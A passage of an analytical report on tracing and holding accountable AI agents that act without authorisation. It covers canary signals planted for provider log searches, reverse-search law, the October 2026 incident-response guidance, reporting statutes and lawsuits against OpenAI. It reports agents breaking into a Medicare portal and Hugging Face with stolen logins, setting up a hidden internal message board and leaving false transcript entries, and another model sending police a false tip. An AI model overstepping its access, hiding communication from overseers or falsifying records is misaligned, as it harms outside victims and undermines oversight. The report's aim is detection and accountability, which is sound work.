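C(*k*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

for every *i* from *m* to *k*, where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signals out of *k*. The table uses a *p* of 10% for unrelated sessions and assumes that 90% of the signals reach the log of the right one.

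| Signals planted | Matches required | Chance of finding the right session | Average false matches in 50,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 23 |
| 7 | 7 | 48% | 0.005 |
| 7 | 5 | 97% | 9 |

Planting seven signals and requiring five matches is better than planting five and requiring four, because the provider can tolerate losing two signals instead of one while still requiring more matches. But adding signals makes the planted text stranger, which limits how many the provider can use in practice.

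The estimate of 0.5 false matches assumes that the signals occur independently, which real signals often do not. Suppose the five signals are all typical of worried customers calling a bank. Each still occurs in 10% of all sessions, but in the 1% of sessions that are banking calls, each occurs 70% of the time. About 17% of the banking calls then contain all five signals, which produces 84 false matches. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of individual signals does not show how often they occur together.

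### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. They used a small version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write the conversations, each between an agent and a person. These covered 21 harmful scenarios, such as scams and harassment, and 21 harmless ones, such as customer support. They planted the signals in the person's messages. When the agent passed the text on unchanged, the provider's search found nearly all the exact strings and made almost no false matches.

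The web tests ran 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through seven kinds of software that agents use to tidy a page before the model reads it. Strings in the visible text survived simple tidying almost intact. Extraction by a language model was the harshest treatment, but each type of visible string still survived it more than 60% of the time. In the hacking tests, an agent running on Qwen tried to recover a hidden string from each of 15 websites built with deliberate weaknesses.

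Signals carried by meaning gave many more false matches. These are the revised paper's rates with five planted signals, and the number of false matches each rate would produce in a window of 50,000 sessions.

| Setting | Right session found | Unrelated sessions matched | False matches in 50,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 5,300 |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 750 |
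| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 1,800 |

Even the lowest of these totals is far above the 0.5 in the idealised example, and a large provider might have many more than 50,000 sessions in its window. The provider would rank the matches by strength and have staff review the best candidates rather than punish anyone automatically, but reviewing 750 sessions at five minutes each would take one person more than 60 hours.

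Stricter settings reduce false matches but miss more marked sessions. In the hacking exercises with seven signals planted and five required, one setting of the classifier found every marked session but also matched 3.8% of the unmarked ones. The strictest setting reduced false matches to 0.1%, or 50 in 50,000, but found only 72% of the marked sessions. These figures are rough. Chocron and colleagues measured false matches on 150 unmarked hacking sessions, too few to establish a rate near 1 in 100,000, and they acknowledge that they chose their preferred setting after seeing the results.

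The choice of signals probably matters as much as the settings. An early version of the paper used conspicuous page designs, such as countdown banners with warnings of scarce stock. When five of these were planted and a match required at least two, the search made practically no false matches on about 7,000 unmarked pages. The revised version uses ordinary kinds of site, such as a charity's or a local shop's. These are harder for an operator to spot, but many innocent agents visit such sites every day.

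An authority could reduce false matches by planting a fresh set of signals and searching again. At the rates for conversations, a second round would cut 750 false matches to about 11, and a third would leave fewer than one, while the right session would pass all three rounds about 90% of the time. These figures again assume that the rounds are independent, but a customer whose work resembles the planted text may match every time. The agent also has to stay active long enough for three rounds.

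### Results against uncooperative operators

Chocron and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to remove the signals. In conversations, only about a fifth of the exact strings then reached the model, while signals carried by meaning got through much more often. In the hacking exercises, the search required five of the seven planted signals. It still found 97% of the marked sessions when the simulated operator knew nothing about the signals, and 84% when the operator knew the full list but not which signals had been drawn from it.

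In conversations, the result depended heavily on how many matches the provider required. With nine signals planted, the search found 92% of marked conversations against the better-informed operator when the provider required two matches, but only 47% when it required four. Each signal occurred by chance in 0.5% of unmarked conversations. If the signals were independent, the two-match rule would produce about 44 false matches in 50,000 sessions and the four-match rule almost none. A provider facing such an operator therefore has to choose between reviewing dozens of unmarked sessions and missing about half of the marked ones.

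Chocron and colleagues argue that operators who remove signals damage their own agents. Their best evidence comes from exact strings in the hacking exercises. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts without interference but only 4 of 45 when the simulated operator was searching for signals, a loss that an operator would be unlikely to accept.

The evidence is weaker for signals carried by meaning. With five planted, the agent succeeded in 21% of attempts when nobody interfered and 25% against the best-informed operator. Each figure comes from 28 sessions, so the difference is well within chance, but this comparison gives no evidence that interfering reduced the agent's success. Success did fall in the expected order with three, six and seven signals. All these tests used small models, and a more capable model might remove signals with less damage.

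The computation needed to search the logs looks manageable. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time to find an exact string grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching text in the numerical form that providers already store for the model was about twice as fast as searching the characters. Providers can also divide a log among many machines. The timing tests did not cover signals carried by meaning. To find those, a provider would have to run a classifier on every session in the window and keep the necessary data until the search was over.

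### When a search can work

A planted signal is useless once the agent has stopped reading. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had finished months before Services Australia heard of the break-in, and the model that sent Philadelphia's police a false tip submitted only one form. There may be little time even during a live attack, since some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours.

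However, a victim may not need to plant anything. Chocron and colleagues point out that any string the agent has already read can serve as a signal if it is long enough to be unique in the search window. The Medicare portal had sent parts of its program files and settings to OpenAI's agent. If Services Australia had noticed the break-in, it could have given AI providers a distinctive line from those files to search for.

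Stolen credentials happened to work like planted signals after the Hugging Face intrusion, when Hugging Face and OpenAI compared them on 20 July. If Hugging Face had sent the main providers a few distinctive strings on 13 July, when it shut the agents out, OpenAI might have recognised its own agents a week earlier. But OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions, because no customer had started those agents.

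The provider must also have a log to search, though even a temporary one would be enough if the authority acted quickly. The method therefore fails for customers whose contracts forbid logging and for open-weight models on private hardware. It works for open-weight models that a company hosts for customers, if the company cooperates.

Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider will cooperate, search faithfully and not warn the operator, because a provider caught cheating would suffer legally and commercially. This is reasonable when police are investigating a customer of a large company with a reputation to protect. It is less safe if the provider is the operator, or is based in a country whose authorities have no interest in the case. An authority that does not know which model the agent uses also has to ask every provider, and if one refuses, the authority cannot tell whether that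 provider would have found a match.

A match proves only that a session received the planted text. A security researcher's agent might have opened the same folder, or a shopping agent might have visited the same page. To connect the session with the offence, somebody has to read the transcript and find the criminal act.

### From the account to a person

US investigators have already used known text to find an account. heise online's *Precedent* describes a case in which Department of Homeland Security officers knew of two requests that a suspected darknet administrator had made to ChatGPT, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. They used the requests to order OpenAI to hand over the user's other conversations and the names, addresses and payment data on the account. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* calls this the first known federal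 warrant to identify an unknown user by searching for prompts.

Such data shows who registered or paid for an account, but that person may not be the one who set the agent to work. If a thief has used a stolen key, like those the agents in Amazon's decoys were hunting for, the search leads to the key's owner, who is another victim. A sudden change in network addresses, working hours or types of task may show the provider that somebody else has taken over the account, but it does not identify the thief.

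Tracing an agent to a shared account identifies an organisation, which then has to work out who was responsible. Its security tools may not help. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, warns that they cannot distinguish a coding agent from the developer whose account it uses. Investigators would need the organisation's records of who started which agent and with what instructions. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft proposal for records of agents' behaviour, argues that the people or organisations responsible for agents need such records anyway to demonstrate due diligence.

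Some accounts belong to intermediaries. Vapi, for example, lets customers build telephone agents on models from several providers. If the intermediary pays for the model, the provider may be able to trace the agent only to the intermediary, which then has to identify the customer from its own records.

If the account is registered under a false name, investigators can identify the person only from the payment, the network addresses or the conversations themselves. Even if they can't, the provider can close the account, and the account may connect several attacks that seemed unrelated.

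Even the correct operator may not be the offender. If an attacker hijacked the agent through prompt injection, the search would lead to an operator who may have asked for something harmless. The account is valuable as evidence because its transcript might show the hidden instructions arriving, or the operator explicitly asking for a burglary. Investigators can use the account to identify whom to question, but they have to establish the mental element from the instructions and from what the operator knew.

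### Who may order a search of everyone's sessions

Chocron and colleagues would allow only registered authorities to request a search. The provider would authenticate and record every request, and review it before identifying anyone. This would stop an angry individual from using the system to unmask a stranger. But their examples of authorities include companies as well as police forces, and a shop might describe a researcher's price-comparison agent as abusive to learn who was behind it.

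The law is unsettled when police ask a company to trace an agent to its account. Lawyers call this a reverse search, because police start with something they know is in the account and ask whose it is, whereas they ordinarily name an account and ask for its contents. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, observed that OpenAI's policy in October 2025 required requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Taken literally, that condition rules out searches for an unknown account.

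The closest guidance from the US Supreme Court is *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about mobile phone location data. Police investigating the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones near the building. To comply, Google searched 592 million accounts, according to *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a law review article. In June 2026, the Court held that obtaining the suspect's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the majority left open whether the warrant met two further requirements: probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime, and a particular description of what police may search.

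*Chatrie* did not concern conversations with AI models, but people may have a stronger claim to privacy in those conversations. Colorado's highest court held in 2023 that people have a privacy interest in their search histories, and that searching involves free expression, which affects how courts must evaluate a warrant for those histories. Best Lawyers argues that a prompt reveals more than a search, since people often explain their motives and reason aloud. EFF, a digital rights group, maintains that police need a warrant for chat logs. According to Stanford CIS (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm goes further, having argued before *Chatrie* that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the main federal law on stored communications probably does not authorise them.

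A search for a planted random string should be easier to defend than the search in *Chatrie*. An unrelated customer is very unlikely to have a 30-character code that investigators have just invented, whereas many innocent people may have been near the credit union. The provider can search a window of a few minutes and disclose nothing about sessions that do not match. But software still has to examine every session in that window, and Ohm's objection that no law authorises such searches would remain.

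Searches by meaning are much harder to justify. At the published rates, one search of 50,000 conversations would put about 750 innocent customers under suspicion, and someone would have to read at least some of their sessions to clear them. A court could limit the harm by splitting the order into two steps. The provider would first report only how many sessions matched, then disclose a name only after a judge had seen evidence that the matching session contained the offence.

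Private parties may also want these searches. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) warns that data outside the Fourth Amendment's protection is open to private litigants through civil discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence. If courts decide that providers' logs are unprotected, a company that suspected a competitor of copying its website could plant a string in its own pages, sue, and ask the court to order a search of every customer's sessions for that string.

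## The October 2026 federal guidance and the duties to log and report

Every method of tracing an agent requires records, and developers have mostly decided for themselves what to record and whom to tell. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary advice on both questions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Laws in the EU, California and New York bind developers, but legislators wrote them with much greater harm in mind than a break-in at a statistics website or a false police tip.

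The phrase "super intelligence" in the title means "artificial intelligence" and doesn't imply greater ability, so an "SI agent" is an AI agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use the new term in place of the old one.

### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. The policy can be implicit, and the action need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that was not a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

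A control incident is one that an agent causes, while a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its information. One act can be both, as when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. But the agencies also mention unauthorised payments, movements of machinery and messages to outsiders, none of which requires hacking.

The definition is harder to apply to the tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic presumably never wanted its model to give evidence in a murder case, so the tip may have broken an implicit policy. But Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks on web pages and perform them, and had not forbidden it to submit forms. The company could argue that the model followed its instructions, or that one message caught by a spam filter was not significant. Even then, the tip would probably count as a near-miss.

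The agencies treat an act caused by an attacker as instructed. This excludes prompt injection, models with a deliberately planted backdoor, and the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Claude did what its operators wanted. The distinction makes sense for a document about developers losing control of their own agents, but responders may not know at first whether a hidden instruction caused the act, so they need to preserve the same evidence in either case.

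In its announcement, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that relied on this wording might ignore the message board that OpenAI's agents set up on an internal server in May. The guidance's definition could include the message board, which would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

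### The ten practices

The practices follow an incident from preparation to public disclosure.

| Stage | Practice | Main advice to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, and expect them to find weaknesses |
| Prepare | 2. Organisational readiness | Hold drills, accept reports from outsiders and bring in external auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do and watch for departures |
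| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from clean copies and test the new controls before restarting |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts |
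| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties, then volunteer information on incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

For the third practice, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host and the network. In the Medicare break-in, a monitor at the model layer could have read the agent's reasoning about how to get past an obstacle. A monitor at the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to its tools, could have seen the unusual query that the agent sent to the portal. The host, the machine running the agent, might have shown nothing odd because the agent was attacking a remote server. The network log would have shown when and how often the agent contacted that server.

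Several layers help when one is wrong or incomplete. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained false entries, and none gave a time for each action. A network log made by separate equipment would have supplied times and might have exposed some of the false entries. Developers can also plant canaries inside the test environment, such as a login that no agent needs for its task. Any use of that login raises an alarm.

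Under the guidance, besides keeping transcripts, developers should preserve the model's parameters, intermediate versions from training, and rejected tool calls, as far as investigators need them. A rejected call can be valuable evidence because it shows what the agent attempted. People should verify the key facts, and models from another family should cross-check the analysis. Wijk and colleagues had no such cross-check when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which that model had taken part.

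The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that senior leaders should approve a restart after an incident only if they are satisfied with the risk. That safeguard depends on what the leaders know. OpenAI's leaders could have approved the restart of 7 July in good faith, because the incident handlers did not yet understand how significant the agents' message board was. The agencies' advice to replay an incident against the strengthened controls is a better check because it tests the controls directly. But a replay tests only the route the agents took last time, and they may find another.

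National Law Review mentions no deadline for telling victims, the government or the public. The agencies ask developers to notify organisations whose systems an agent exploited on the way to its final target. They also want voluntary reports to explain the unsanctioned action as well as the compromised system. Such explanations would improve on many of the disclosures in Manifold Security's ledger, which leave out most details of how the agent was set up.

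### What voluntary guidance can achieve

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the October 2026 document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. Developers are not legally required to follow it, but lawyers writing in National Law Review expect it to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably. If they are right, a victim suing a developer could ask why the company had not kept the recommended logs. The agencies state that they are not giving legal or compliance advice.

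The same lawyers advise companies, where appropriate, to put lawyers in charge of incident investigations, so that legal privilege protects the findings. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could prevent people harmed by an incident from seeing the report. The lawyers also warn that preserving everything the agencies recommend may conflict with a company's retention schedules and its duties to minimise personal data. Companies need to settle that conflict before an incident, because staff who follow a routine deletion schedule may destroy evidence.

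### Is the guidance written for laboratories and not for victims?

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes argues that the agencies wrote for the wrong audience. He is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, a cloud security company, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies to watch their own systems more closely.

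By Parnes's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests between July and October 2026. His own tally of reports and documented cases exceeds 80. About half reached an outside party, and none of the outside parties he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. The guidance names organisations that train or test agents as its audience, but the agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers, the organisations that put agents to use. The NSA goes further and urges all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices. Parnes therefore overstates when he says that the guidance names only organisations that train or test agents, and he quotes the line about deployers himself.

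Still, Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were not using the agents that affected them. The guidance could help them only by advising developers to open a channel for reports from outsiders and to notify affected parties. It has no instructions for an organisation that an agent has attacked. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners in four other countries published in May, leaves the same gap because it is for organisations that adopt agents.

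Parnes's practical advice would have helped in the Medicare case. He tells organisations to make sure developers can find the right contact. OpenAI's warning went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat unread for 35 hours. He also recommends keeping logs for longer, because many companies delete them after 90 days. Services Australia was still checking its logs on 18 September, 91 days after the break-in by Australian dates. On a 90-day schedule, it would have lost the relevant ones the day before. The delay was longer in a case Parnes cites, where Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

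Parnes's other main complaint is that the four monitoring layers do not include identity, meaning records of which account or access token was used and what permissions it had. An agent with a stolen token can look legitimate to a cloud service, but it does not control the receiving system's records of that token unless it takes over the system that keeps them. He advises companies to check the agent's own description of events against such records.

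Parnes is right that identity is missing from the list of layers. But NIST, NSA and CISA include credential management among the standard preparations and tell developers to limit agents' access to sensitive systems. They also recommend revoking credentials after an incident and, as ExecutiveGov notes, cite a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. The agencies therefore say more about restricting and revoking credentials than about monitoring their use. Parnes also notes that they tell developers to revoke only credentials under their own control, which is sensible because OpenAI could not cancel Hugging Face's credentials and had to ask Hugging Face to do so.

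Identity records would have helped against the agents that used stolen logins at Hugging Face, but they would have shown little in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, because neither agent logged in. Services Australia needed to recognise a strange query to a public interface, and the police needed a way to tell a machine's message from a witness's.

NIST's own workshop supports part of the criticism. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting of more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants wanted stronger control of the accounts and permissions that agents use, and contract terms that say when a supplier must report an incident. But they warned that conventional monitoring, including identity monitoring, can miss prompt injection and unauthorised actions, and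 they wanted records of the agent's reasoning as well. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response and may revise its guidance on logs. Those documents would be a natural place for advice to victims.

### Which laws require a report

Breach-notification laws generally require the organisation whose data was exposed to report the breach, which is little use if it hasn't noticed. The newer AI laws put the duty to report on the developer or supplier of the AI system.

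| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national market surveillance authority | Generally 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
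| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The EU Act requires a report of a "serious incident", meaning one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, or as safety components of regulated products. These systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. National Law Review's *EU Digital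 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to the two dates in the table. The later date applies to AI in regulated products.

The duty on general-purpose models already applies to the most powerful ones sold in the EU. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for its signatories, including five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

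SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by someone tampering with or stealing its parameters, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

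California's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to describing a crime by an AI agent. It covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. But it applies only when there is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an agent's theft of $1 million would fall far below the threshold.

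New York's law follows California's closely but sets a shorter deadline. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the law's starting date. Neither state law sets a period for keeping agents' transcripts. The Vanguard USA mentions a U.S. Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### Would these rules have covered the two incidents?

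The table assumes that each rule was in force and applied to the developer.

| Rule | Keep logs of the session? | Report the Medicare break-in? | Report the false tip? | Tell the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October guidance (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Probably, at least as a near-miss | Yes for the break-in, unclear for the tip |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Yes, for six months | Probably not | Probably not | No |
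| EU duty on general-purpose models | No general duty | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | No |

The Medicare break-in falls below the legal thresholds because, as far as anyone has established, the agent hurt nobody, took no personal information and disrupted nothing. Under the EU's code of practice, OpenAI might have had to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach, though a signatory could dispute that the breach was serious. The false tip could have affected someone's rights if it had named a suspect and reached a detective, but it did neither.

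The rules probably would not have applied to either incident. The EU Act generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents took place outside the EU. An agent that researches medical spending or practises on web forms is also unlikely to count as a high-risk system, so the six-month logging rule would not normally cover it. If the rule did apply, six months would have been long enough for both incidents, which the developers discovered within 55 and 72 days, but it would not have guaranteed that any record of the August 2025 visa applications survived.

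Even if both acts had met every definition, the deadlines would have made more difference in one case than in the other. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so it would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule and 27 August under California's. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after both dates. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, six days after New York's deadline but six days before California's.

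Those reports would also have gone to a state office, which has no duty under either law to tell an Australian agency or a city police force. A developer could therefore comply fully while the victim remained unaware. The October guidance covers the break-in better, because it directs developers to notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited. It is less clear whether that includes the Philadelphia police, because their form worked as intended.

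Legislators had a reason for setting the thresholds high. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unintended acts by its agents, and a small state office that received a report of every such act from every developer might miss the dangerous ones. Separate duties would reduce this problem if the law required developers to tell the affected organisation about any unauthorised access, and to tell the government only about serious cases. Sending an extra email takes the developer little effort, and the affected organisation can better judge what the access might have exposed.

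### Checking what developers report

All these rules apply only after the developer has found something and chosen to call it an incident. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds are urging the administration to adopt mandatory federal standards and independent testing. Existing proposals rely on auditors, evaluators working inside the companies, or voluntary commitments.

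An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures. At OpenAI, an auditor could have checked the alarm of 27 June against the rules for stopping a test, or asked whether the people who approved the restart had received the evidence about the message board. The October guidance recommends that companies use external auditors and evaluators to assess controls, monitoring and detection, but each company decides whether to hire them.

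Auditors would have little chance of finding undisclosed incidents by reading transcripts at random. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found break-ins in seven runs. An auditor who read 10,000 of those transcripts at random would have about a 1 in 6,900 chance of seeing any of the seven. The auditor would need to read about 45 million to have a 50% chance.

Testing the company's own search is more practical. Suppose an auditor secretly adds 50 transcripts of known offences to the records. If the search finds 45, the best estimate is that it catches 90% of such cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. If it finds all 50, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 6%. These figures apply only to offences like the planted ones, so a search that reliably finds break-ins may still miss a polite message in a police tip form.

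An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a longer period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. The evaluator could see an alarm when it went off, ask the staff on duty why a test was continuing and check that a later report matched their answers. Wijk and colleagues arrived at OpenAI after the attack and had no mandate to examine these questions.

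Because the company still controls the evaluator's access, the evaluator may hesitate to press for a report that the company does not want to make. To be effective, evaluators would need a right to see the alarms directly and to contact victims or regulators without the company's approval.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a weaker check. President Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could verify that a company has the controls and uses them. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company could drop the auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law.

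Auditors and embedded evaluators cannot tell from the developer's records alone what happened on someone else's server. If developers followed the guidance and shared timelines and transcripts, a victim such as Services Australia could check them against its own logs, provided the developer contacted it before it deleted those logs.

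## Who can be charged once the act is found

Logs and disclosures can show what an agent did, but to bring a criminal charge, prosecutors also need a person or company with the mental state the crime requires. By mid-November 2026, the summer's intrusions had led to lawsuits and official inquiries, but no prosecutor had announced charges. OpenAI had trained, hosted and started the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the company behind the intrusion was known, but it was still unclear whether anyone there had committed a crime.

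### What the federal hacking law requires

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley questioned FBI director Kash Patel about the intrusions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Patel said the bureau should go after people who had created such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then changed and spread.

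Patel was describing criminals who build an agent or alter someone else's. OpenAI fit neither description in July, because it had built its model lawfully and was running it itself. Patel was also talking about how to use limited resources, so his answer does not settle whether such a company has broken the law. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation at that point.

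The obvious federal charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that punishes only knowing or intentional access. OpenAI deliberately started its agents, but it may not have intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, sees no indication that the companies told their agents to enter another network. He thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's own intention to its maker.

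Michael Zweiback, who once led a team of federal cybercrime prosecutors in Los Angeles, believes the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. That view is hard to reconcile with the wording of the CFAA. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage to a computer, but only by a person who intentionally entered it without authorisation, so recklessness alone is not enough.

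Repeated incidents might weaken a developer's defence, but criminal law does not usually treat statistical certainty that an offence will occur as knowledge of a particular offence. In US criminal law, a person generally causes a result knowingly if she is practically certain that her conduct will cause it. AISI found unsanctioned action in 8.2% of its July runs. If a developer that knew this rate ran 50 more independent tests under the same conditions, the chance of at least one such action would be 1 − 0.918⁵⁰, or about 98.6%. A large construction company may be similarly certain that an accident will kill somebody on its sites in the next 20 years, but prosecutors don't accuse it of knowingly killing the worker who dies.

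### The lawsuits and official inquiries

Civil claimants can avoid some of these difficulties. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused them "to be accessed". The second phrase helps LASST because it could cover a company whose agents accessed the systems, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

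LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". This stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The law would not help a prosecutor either, because it applies only to civil claims for harm to the plaintiff.

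The plaintiff's claim to have been harmed is another weak point. LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST is therefore using California's unfair competition law, which private plaintiffs can invoke only if they have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST claims it lost the resources it diverted to educating regulators and the public about the attack.

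California case law gives that claim some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the test by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission and require changes to how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

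The case that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November is stronger because the state does not need to show that it lost anything. He accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, of misleading the public about its safety practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. These claims concern how the company ran its tests and what it said about them, so the state can win without proving that anybody intended the intrusion.

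OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That bears on whether the state is being fair, but it is a poor answer to the charge of foreseeability, because OpenAI had more reason to expect the problem if every laboratory has identified it.

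The fines might be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It also reports that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. In October, OpenAI was spending more than that each day to search its old transcripts. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more.

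| Who acted | What they did | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Republican state attorneys general | Told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve evidence | Better records for later cases |
| Senator Hawley | Demanded documents from OpenAI on 9 September | Hearings and new legislation |
| LASST | Sued OpenAI on 29 September | A court order |
| Federal Trade Commission | Was investigating OpenAI and other developers by 30 September | Civil enforcement |
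| California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI on 16 November | A court order, fines and loss of profits |
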